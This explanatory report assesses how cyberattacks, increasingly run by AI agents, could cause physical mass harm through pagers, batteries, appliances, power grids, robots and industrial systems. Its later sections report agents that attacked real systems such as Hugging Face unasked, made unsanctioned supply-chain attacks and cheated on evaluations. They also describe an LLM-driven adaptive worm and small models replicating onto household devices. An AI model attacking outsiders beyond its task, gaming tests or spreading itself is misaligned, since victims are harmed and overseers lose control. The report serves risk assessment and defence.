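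On 17 September the pagers received a message and began to buzz or beep. Many people picked them up to look at the screen, which helps explain why so many lost eyes and fingers. UN human rights experts said around 500 people had severe eye injuries (OHCHR, 2024). Survivors told Mroue and El Deeb that the pagers exploded whether or not anyone pressed a button.

Lebanon's health ministry counted 12 dead and more than 2,750 injured on the first day of the attacks, then 30 dead and more than 750 wounded on the second, according to The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah still reeling*. That makes 42 deaths, but other totals are lower. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*, gave 37 in the week of the attacks, and StratNews Global's *One Year On, Lebanese Survivors Of Israel’s Pager Attack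 Fight For Recovery* gives 39. The eye injuries alone are about ten times the American threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of these accounts mentions AI.

If about 4,000 pagers were in use, there were roughly seven injuries for every ten pagers and one death for every 330. Consumer Watchdog's calculation for hacked cars, before its adjustment for malicious intent, came to one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. Pagers did more harm per device because people keep them close to their bodies and an explosion leaves no time for a fallback to work. About 4% of the people hurt by the walkie-talkies died, compared with 0.4% for the pagers. An electronic message set off both, so the difference must come from the devices or from where people carried them.

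Türk called the attacks "a new development in warfare" and argued that they broke international law, because Israel could not have known who was holding each device or who was nearby. Israeli security officials reject this. They told Mroue and El Deeb that only Hezbollah members received the pagers, and that tests had ensured an explosion would harm only the person holding one. But a 12-year-old boy lost an eye after picking up his father's pager.

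### The explosive and the signal

Within two days, Lebanese investigators concluded that someone had put explosives in the devices before they reached the country and detonated them with electronic messages. Arab News' *Explosives put in devices before they arrived in Lebanon* (2024) reports these findings, citing a letter from Lebanon's UN mission to the Security Council.

An electronic signal set off the pagers, but they could injure people only because Israel had put explosives in them before Hezbollah received them. Sending the signal to thousands of pagers at once was the easier part, because pagers are built to receive messages. Someone who hacked every unmodified pager in Lebanon could have made them all beep but could not have used them to injure anyone.

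Michael Horowitz, a security consultant, told CNN (2024) that the pager bombing "isn't an attack that could affect all pagers". The billions of devices already in people's homes would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to repeat it. The attacker would have to get explosives into new devices and persuade the intended victims to accept them. An AI agent on a distant server would need people and workshops to do that.

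### Whether software can make a battery explode

Before Lebanon announced its findings, Hezbollah and the Lebanese foreign ministry blamed a cyberattack. According to Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, they suggested that malicious software had overheated the pagers' batteries.

Damage, overcharging or a short circuit can send a lithium-ion battery into thermal runaway, in which it heats up, gives off gas and may burst. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, as much energy as a 3-kilowatt kettle uses in 18 seconds. That is enough to start a fire, but a battery releases its energy far more slowly than an explosive does.

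In the Los Angeles Times' *How could pagers in Lebanon have been rigged to explode?* (2024), battery specialists doubted that a wireless signal could cause even a fire in a pager that had not been physically modified. They explained that an attacker might remotely switch off the software that keeps charging safe, but Hezbollah's members were wearing their pagers rather than charging them. Makers also design modern electronics to prevent overheating. Scott Moura, who studies battery safety at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it would be "much easier to physically modify" a pager.

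Ofodike Ezekoye of the University of Texas at Austin said in Dawn's *What caused pagers across Lebanon to explode* that typically only a fully charged battery can catch fire or explode. A hacker who reached every phone of one model would therefore be unable to ignite many of them. Those that did burn would probably give some warning because, according to Lawfare, a battery overheats and catches fire before it explodes. The owner might have time to throw it away. Ezekoye told the Los Angeles Times that it was "very rare" for such a battery to kill someone, although another engineer, Michael Pecht, had worked on legal cases in which batteries burned people's legs or badly injured their faces.

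One experiment suggests that software can sometimes bypass the protections. In L'Orient Today's *Pager explosions*, Adrien Demarez says that researchers at Tencent claimed in 2020 to have set smartphones on fire by hacking their chargers. The charger had to be in direct contact with the phone. This is more worrying than an attack on a pager in a pocket because many people charge their phones beside their beds. But most chargers have no internet connection, so it would be hard to alter many at once. Demarez knew of no way to remotely detonate the battery of an unmodified phone.

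In two product recalls in 2016, a shared battery fault made every device more dangerous, but the devices failed at different times. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone worldwide because its batteries caught fire and sometimes exploded. CNN points out that there were dozens of reports, not thousands, and that the fires did not happen together. A fire risk also led to the recall of about 500,000 hoverboards.

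Justin Cappos warned in 2017 that hackers could kill millions of people through their cars, but he told CNN that a normal person with a lithium-ion battery need not be "over-concerned".

These opinions concern small batteries, but an electric bicycle's battery holds roughly 30 times as much energy as a phone's. People often charge it in a hallway, where a fire can block the way out. To start a fire, a hacker would still have to get past the battery's own protection circuit, which in many designs has no connection to the internet.

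### Heaters, ovens and cut-outs

A plugged-in heater can draw power for hours, so it could release far more energy than a phone battery. Makers therefore fit many heaters and kettles with a thermal cut-out, a switch that cuts the power when the appliance gets too hot. The switch is often a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, so nobody can disable it over the internet. Safety standards for household appliances generally require tests with the normal temperature control disabled. The cut-out is a firmer limit on control authority than a software check like the Jeep's.

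A cut-out limits overheating, but an appliance can still burn objects inside or touching it at normal operating temperatures. An oven at its maximum temperature can ignite a cardboard box left inside, and a heater can scorch a curtain that has fallen on it. Some makers reduce the risk by requiring the owner to press a button on the oven before it accepts remote commands.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker switches on a million ovens that look empty, all at once. If one in 10,000 starts a fire, and one fire in 100 kills somebody, there would be 100 fires and one death. For 50 people to die, one oven in 200 would have to start a fire, unless the fires also became deadlier. The fires might become deadlier if hundreds broke out in one city on the same evening, because its fire brigade can deal with a few extra fires but not with hundreds.

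### Switching appliances together to disrupt the grid

Appliances could also do harm through the electricity they use. A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to match demand from second to second. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If the frequency drops too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators. A jump in demand can also overload a power line. If that line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then fail too.

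*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), a Princeton University study, simulated what would happen if an attacker switched on large numbers of internet-connected appliances at once. The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances and that they were in the right area, and added the extra demand to computer models of real grids.

| Sudden rise in demand | Grid model | Appliances needed | Result in the simulation |
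|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Small model of the western North American grid | About 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters | All generators disconnect |
| 1% | Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak | About 210,000 air conditioners | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unmet |

The 30% result is less alarming than it looks because the modelled grid is small. Soltan and colleagues count an air conditioner as 1 kilowatt, so 90,000 of them draw 90 megawatts. If that is 30% of demand, the whole grid in the model uses about 300 megawatts. Demand across the United States peaks at about 500,000 megawatts in winter. The researchers calculated that an attacker who controlled two air conditioners in every North American home with a smart thermostat in 2018 could change demand by 35,000 megawatts, or 7% of that peak.

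The Polish result is more worrying because it requires only 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households. Criminals have controlled more devices than that before. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices used to attack websites in 2016, reached about 600,000. But most of those were cameras and routers, which use little power, and they were scattered around the world.

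In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied that the Princeton simulations left out protections that grids already have for natural shocks, such as the sudden loss of a power station. One is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency drops so that the rest can keep power. The researchers built a tool that models how protective equipment reacts as failures spread, and applied it to a large North American transmission grid. They concluded that the protections would contain most of the effect, so an attack might still black out some areas but would be unlikely to bring down the whole grid.

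This is a strong objection, since a model without protections will tend to exaggerate how far failures spread, but it doesn't settle the question. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) argues that an attacker who knows more about the grid and its current condition can carry out more sophisticated attacks than the earlier work considered. It also points to electric car chargers. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, as much as seven of the air conditioners in the Princeton study.

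Grid operators can prepare by keeping larger safety margins. Route Fifty (2019) describes an algorithm that redirects power and adjusts generators so that lines do not fail. In a test on a model of the New England grid, it protected against an attack that raised demand by 9%, while increasing operating costs by about 6%. Route Fifty also cites an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory who thought such attacks were unlikely but could become more likely.

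The simulations measure lost power but don't estimate deaths. A short blackout on a mild evening might kill very few people. But in February 2021, a winter storm cut power to millions of homes in Texas, some for several days, and killed more than 200 people, many of them from the cold. Deaths from an attack through appliances would therefore depend heavily on the weather and on how quickly engineers could restore power. Soltan and colleagues found that switching appliances on during the restart could destabilise the grid again, which would lengthen the blackout.

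### Household and humanoid robots

Unlike most household devices, robots can move around and push against people. The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid models. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists three humanoid models and two four-legged ones with the flaw.

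A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), reports that the flaw could give an intruder full control of a robot's computer. A hacked robot could then take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range without human help. Miller and Valasek had thought a hack could spread between Jeeps in a similar way. This does not require AI, although an AI-driven worm might adapt better to different robots.

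The takeover would spread further if robots came near each other more often. If each hacked robot infected an average of 0.5 others, an attack on one would end after reaching about two in total. At an average of 0.9, it would reach about ten. Above one, it could keep growing until no robots were left to infect or somebody stopped it. The average would probably stay well below one among households with thick walls and one robot each, but it might be close to one or above it in a warehouse or at a trade fair, where many robots are close together.

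*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gives a more favourable view of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Its researchers tried to break the two layers of encryption protecting the robot's software. They recovered the key to one layer but failed to break the other in more than 500 attempts, and they rated the robot's security B+. Both assessments can be right, because good encryption of stored files does little to stop an intruder who gets in through the Bluetooth connection.

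After taking over a robot's computer, an attacker would still have to make the robot injure someone. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, it has 70 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1.5-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 145,000. One robot could knock a frail person down the stairs, but a thousand of them would be much less dangerous than a thousand cars. Robots would pose a greater danger if they became heavier or did dangerous work, such as cooking or lifting patients. Researchers have also induced some robots run by language models to act harmfully with carefully worded requests, a method that doesn't require a flaw in the robot's wireless connection.

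According to the survey, researchers found that the G1 regularly sends recorded audio and data about its condition to remote servers. If those servers can also send commands, an attacker who controlled them could direct the robot from beyond Bluetooth range, without using the Bluetooth flaw.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software with a digital connection, including household appliances and robots. It excludes cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. From then on, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers must consider security when they plan, design, develop and maintain a product, and must deal with flaws found later. Some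 products may also need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. A CE mark indicates that a product complies.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and fuller information later, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

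A 24-hour deadline would be useless against an attack that finishes in minutes, like the one in Lebanon. It is more useful when criminals test a flaw on a few devices before using it widely. The duty also applies only if somebody has exploited the flaw, so a discovery by researchers, such as the one in Unitree's robots, does not trigger it on its own.

Older products get much less protection. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty still covers them. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says manufacturers are responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's operational life, but Addleshaw Goddard says this responsibility lasts only for the support period. If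 so, the maker of an ageing connected oven might have to tell the authorities that criminals were exploiting a flaw in it, but not have to repair the flaw.

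## AI agents as attackers

An ageing connected oven may have flaws that its maker will never repair, but criminals have had little reason to look for them, because the search takes a skilled person's time and the result may not work on another maker's oven. An AI agent could do the search with little human effort and then start on the next model. It could therefore make reach and replication, two of the five steps from software to mass injury, much easier. It could extend reach by finding more ways in, and help with replication by adapting an attack to different devices and running many intrusions at once.

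How much an agent can control depends on whether software or physical design sets the limits. Where only software prevents a dangerous movement, as with the Jeep's low-speed checks, an agent may find a way around it. It can't reprogram a kettle's thermal cut-out or a train's fail-safe air brakes. An agent also can't make a parked car dangerous, but it could wait until rush hour, when more cars are moving.

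### Simulated attacks on office and industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two practice networks for agents to attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the US company Anthropic, was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10.

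The other network, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to physical harm because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April, but a newer version of the model did so a few weeks later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

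| Model | Office network (32 steps) | Industrial network (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers between it and the industrial controls. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Those failures are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can operate industrial controls. The three later successes are better evidence that it can, at least in a simulation.

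With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert somebody. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with network access. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

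In July AISI also reported finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which raises some doubt about how they earn their scores. AISI has since tested newer models, but its blog lists no later result for the industrial network.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because they completed almost all of the longest tasks in the test, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

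Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which helps only until an equally capable open-weight model, one that anyone can download, is available. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that the gap is not a basis for predicting whether open-weight models will match the latest jump in capability.

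### A worm that adapts to each machine

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and once owners repair those particular flaws, it stops spreading.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, devise an attack on it and try something else if the attack fails. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built the worm and tested it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. They gave each machine a common, real-world vulnerability.

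The worm ran 15 times without human help, for seven days per run. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network exploited, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

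Because the researchers had planted a weakness in every machine, these percentages measure how well the worm breaks into vulnerable computers, not the share of a real company's computers it would take over. They also gave it no way to hide its tracks, so a security team might have caught it quickly. A criminal would probably design a worm to avoid detection.

The worm relied on known weaknesses. Three of them became public only after the model's training had ended, and the worm learned to exploit them by reading published security advisories. Owners need those advisories to protect themselves, but publishing them may now let an attack begin before the repairs are made. Computers that install updates overnight have a reasonable chance of being repaired in time. The recalled Jeeps would not have had that chance, because many of them went without their fix for months.

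No AI company could have shut the worm down, because it did not use a commercial service. Its model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Whenever the worm captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed a copy of the model, and weaker devices sent their queries to that copy. The attacker would pay nothing for the extra computing, because it would run on the victims' machines.

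### Small models on household devices

Most household devices have no powerful graphics processor. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested whether a worm needs one. Their study covers smart ovens, cheap Android TV boxes and similar hardware. A small model, with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), could get itself running on eight of the nine types they tried. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, 15 cheap TV boxes working together could also run a relatively large model, though slowly.

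Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves to another device, but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in a row. This is expected even of a fairly reliable system, since a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will finish all ten only 35% of the time. At 97% per step, it will finish 74% of the time, so a modest improvement in reliability can make a large difference.

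A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did complete the sequence, but only in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some of the security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Straits Times overstates this forecast by reporting that small models are expected to be able to replicate autonomously by then. Passing a simplified test is easier than spreading through people's homes, and Anthropic has not shown any model spreading that way, as Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* points out. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models, because it sells restricted models that compete with them.

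Zhou and Freeman think such a worm might take days to double. If it took three days, one infected device would become about a million after two months. A carmaker's update server could reach as many vehicles far sooner. The slow spread would give people time to notice the worm, but they would have no central point from which to switch it off. If the worm did nothing conspicuous until it had spread widely, it could still act on all the infected devices at once.

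Even then, the AI might be able to do little physical harm. A model that runs on an oven's chip doesn't necessarily control the heating element. If the same chip controls the heat, an intruder might be able to switch the oven on, but the thermal cut-out would still work. A TV box has no dangerous part to control, and it uses too little power to threaten the grid. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a 2025 botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices. If each drew 5 watts, together they would use about 9 megawatts, while the Princeton simulation of a Polish blackout needed 210 megawatts.

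### Agents that attacked real systems

According to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking a hacking test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI then had its own incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users.

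Supply-chain attacks are the kind most relevant to vehicles, because an attacker who compromises a carmaker's software updates could reach the brakes. In September AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. None of these accounts involves a vehicle or other dangerous machine, but they show that an agent can attack an outsider while working on something else, so the first step does not strictly require a person who intends to kill.

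### Attempts on industrial equipment

The best-documented attempt to use AI against operational technology failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One target was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified on its own a computer that was connected to the utility's industrial systems and might be an important target, then looked for a way into those systems. The security company Dragos, which analysed the intrusion with Gambit Security, found no evidence that anyone had got into them.

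Dragos concluded that the AI models produced no new method of attacking industrial equipment but made existing hacking methods much faster to use. In the five-step chain, this speed helps attackers with reach. The attack ended before it became clear whether the models could operate a pump.

That knowledge has been a serious obstacle for human attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two cases from Israel. At a food producer, an intruder set the valves of a refrigeration system so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder had to understand refrigeration to know which ones would do damage. In the other case, somebody wrote malware that, according to the security company Darktrace, could have raised chlorine levels at water treatment plants. But a mistake in its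 code made it delete itself, and its author had never finished the part meant to alter the plant.

AI could help with both problems, because it can correct faulty code and explain how a machine works. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says attackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times analysis. But the Americans and Israelis who sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus built a physical copy of the equipment to practise on. An attacker who has only the manual may discover an error during the attack. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia interfered with the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and their software unexpectedly shut the plant down instead of causing an accident.

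Differences between sites used to limit the scale of such attacks. At a briefing on 20 November 2026, Lee said that until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack separately (reported in Japanese in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*). More standardized equipment makes an attack easier to repeat, and the Toronto worm suggests that AI could handle some of the remaining differences.

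Attackers are also preparing more carefully. Dragos tracked 26 groups that target operational technology, and in 2025 several government-linked groups among them began working out how commands travel through a plant and where they produce physical effects, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). Lee thinks it is safe to predict that attacks on operational technology will kill people. In Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, another Romanian account of the Financial Times analysis, he says the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it gains from such warnings. Lee is concerned about people who use AI, and he thinks talk of AI acting alone distracts from them.

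Figures from Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecommunications group, support him on that point. Its researchers counted about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 7,100 in all of 2025. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but the researchers found no case in which AI had run an automated attack. If they could reliably recognise such attacks, the true share is probably below about 1 in 2,500. That is doubtful, however, because victims often see only the damage. The count also covers only extortion, so it would miss a government agency secretly practising for a war.

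Most criminals have little reason to automate everything or to hurt anyone. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says criminals mostly use AI to trick people into revealing passwords, because this costs less than finding new flaws. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that injuring people is bad for a criminal's business. Katell Thielemann of Gartner worries more about activists and others with non-financial motives, who may now be able to learn what only well-funded states used to know.

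Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, another company that sells industrial protection, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. In April 2026 US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were interfering with industrial controllers, but Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* notes that the warning described disruption and financial losses, not a catastrophic failure. Antena 3 mentions that attacks on supermarket freezers in Europe led a British intelligence agency to help secure tens of thousands of fridges and freezers, but it does not say that AI carried out the attacks. Attackers evidently see a use for everyday appliances in large numbers, although disabling freezers would most obviously spoil food.

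### Amodei's forecast of an AI-run botnet

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports on an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026, in which he calls on the AI industry to slow down. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, so by some time between March and September 2027, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He gives no probability that they will do it.

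Security specialists disagree about whether this is realistic. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of iVerify said a single takeover is nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and said such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, said agents could have a global impact by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers, which would not require taking over the whole internet.

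Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (not the Lee who heads Dragos) argues that the cost of computing would hold agents back. A conventional botnet costs little to run, whereas agents need either a commercial model, whose owner can cut them off, or an open-weight model and the hardware to run it. The Toronto worm weakens this argument considerably, because it ran an open-weight model on hardware it had captured. Lee's argument is stronger for household devices, which can contribute computing power, but so slowly that a botnet made of them might do little reasoning.

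In the passage quoted by Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei puts the possible harm at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage, so he is describing a loss at least 20 times as large. If it counted as property damage, a loss of that size could far exceed California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe even if nobody were injured.

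Expert surveys can blur the same distinction. Rai describes a survey in which 272 specialists gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. The definition of a catastrophe included events causing more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Amodei's botnet could qualify through financial losses alone, so readers can infer little from the 12% about how many people might die. The estimate also covers weapons as well as hacking.

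Attacks on hospitals for money can also injure patients. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case is an AI-assisted attack that accidentally gets out of control and spreads as WannaCry and NotPetya did. He expects ambulances would have to turn back. If patients died at the rate Neprash and her colleagues measured during ransomware attacks, an attack that hit enough hospitals at once could pass the American casualty threshold. The harm comes from switching computers off, so the attack would not have to override a mechanical limit or a fail-safe.

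### Using AI to find and repair flaws

The same skills help defenders. In August 2026, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Antena 3, some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Anthropic is extending Project Glasswing, which promotes the defensive use of its models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. They also suggest dividing networks more strictly, so that one captured machine gives access to fewer others.

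Makers have an advantage before a product is sold, because they can search it for flaws first. After the sale, the attacker's position improves, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the maker has to repair every serious one and get the repair onto every device. If AI finds 100 flaws a month and a maker can repair only 40, the backlog grows by 60 each month, and anyone with a similar model can look for the same flaws.

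Updating software in a hurry can also be dangerous. Antena 3 reports that US officials blamed rushed updates for several failures in November 2026, including one that stopped all air traffic in the United States and another that cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries. President Trump attributed the problems to the installation of new equipment. If the officials are right, AI contributed to the disruption without attacking anyone, by finding flaws faster than organisations could safely repair them. Aircraft can wait on the ground while engineers correct an error, but a carmaker under the same pressure might skip the staged release that would have caught a steering fault.

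In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter warning that there might be only months left to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks. They recommended replacing outdated technology as well as repairing software. For some machines, replacement is the only remedy, and an AI model cannot install the new equipment. Finding the flaw faster would have made little difference to the radio brake link on American freight trains, for example, because the government had known about it for years.

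## How the UK National Risk Register rates cyberattacks on transport

Britain compares possible attacks with floods, pandemics and other emergencies in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July and is meant for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. The register has 95 entries, according to a companion document, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

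### How officials score a risk

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. KPMG used the same approach in its study of a week without train radio.

They then estimate the chance of the scenario happening at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. The five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

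Impact also has five bands. Officials score the harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment, then combine the results. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these examples of the scale:

| Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
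| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Some of the casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. Casualties include people with illnesses and mental health problems as well as injuries.

The register's "moderate" band covers some very serious events. The Urda train collision, which killed 69 people and injured 200, falls within it on both counts. An incident that killed 51 people would pass California's threshold for a catastrophe, but its death toll would be moderate on the UK scale. The pager and walkie-talkie attacks in Lebanon would rate as moderate for deaths but catastrophic for casualties.

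Specialists from industry, charities, universities and government review the scenarios and scores, looking for inconsistent scoring and gaps in the evidence. The government says including a wide range of people helps it avoid groupthink. Officials also give each score a confidence rating.

### What the transport entry assumes

The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* page describes an attack on a critical network or information system in the transport sector. Services stop immediately, perhaps for several hours, and take several days to return to normal. The attack could cause economic and reputational damage and "an increased threat to passenger safety".

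The harm in this scenario is mainly disruption. The page gives no figures for deaths or injuries and does not describe anyone taking control of a vehicle. Its wording appears to date from the 2023 edition, and the government has since updated the scenario.

The page's past examples are mild and did not involve brakes or signals. In 2021 the train operator Northern shut down its new ticket machines after a suspected ransomware attack, and in 2022 an attack took down the Port of London's website without disrupting transport.

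An emphasis on disruption fits the false emergency stops in Poland better than the Urda collision, which happened during a restart. The reference to passenger safety could cover a crash like that, but a hospital couldn't use it to estimate how many injured people to expect.

The main risk matrix for 2026 includes transport under "cyber attacks on infrastructure", which it rates as moderate, with a 5–25% chance over two years. Transport has no separate score in the matrix because the government groups some risks and publishes only their average to protect sensitive information.

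An average score can hide large differences between attacks, because each impact band covers roughly five times as many deaths as the one below. Suppose one attack would kill 8 people and another 1,100. Judged by deaths alone, they would score 1 and 5. Their average score would be 3, which corresponds to 41–200 deaths, but the average number of deaths would be 554. A transport attack could therefore be much more or much less harmful than the group's score suggests.

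### Comparison with other risks

The 2026 matrix identifies risks by number. The rating for terrorist attacks on transport below assumes that they have kept their 2025 number.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure, including transport (average) | Moderate | 5–25% in two years |
| Terrorist attacks on transport | Moderate | 1–5% in two years |
| Conventional attacks on infrastructure (average) | Significant | 1–5% in two years |
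| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | Catastrophic | 5–25% in five years |

The government considers cyberattacks on infrastructure more likely than physical attacks but less harmful on average. For transport, the closest physical comparison is terrorism, which covers attacks involving ships, trains and aircraft. Terrorism has the same impact score as the cyber group, but that doesn't necessarily mean the same number of deaths, because a bomb on a train kills people directly, while the transport cyberattack appears to do most of its harm by stopping services.

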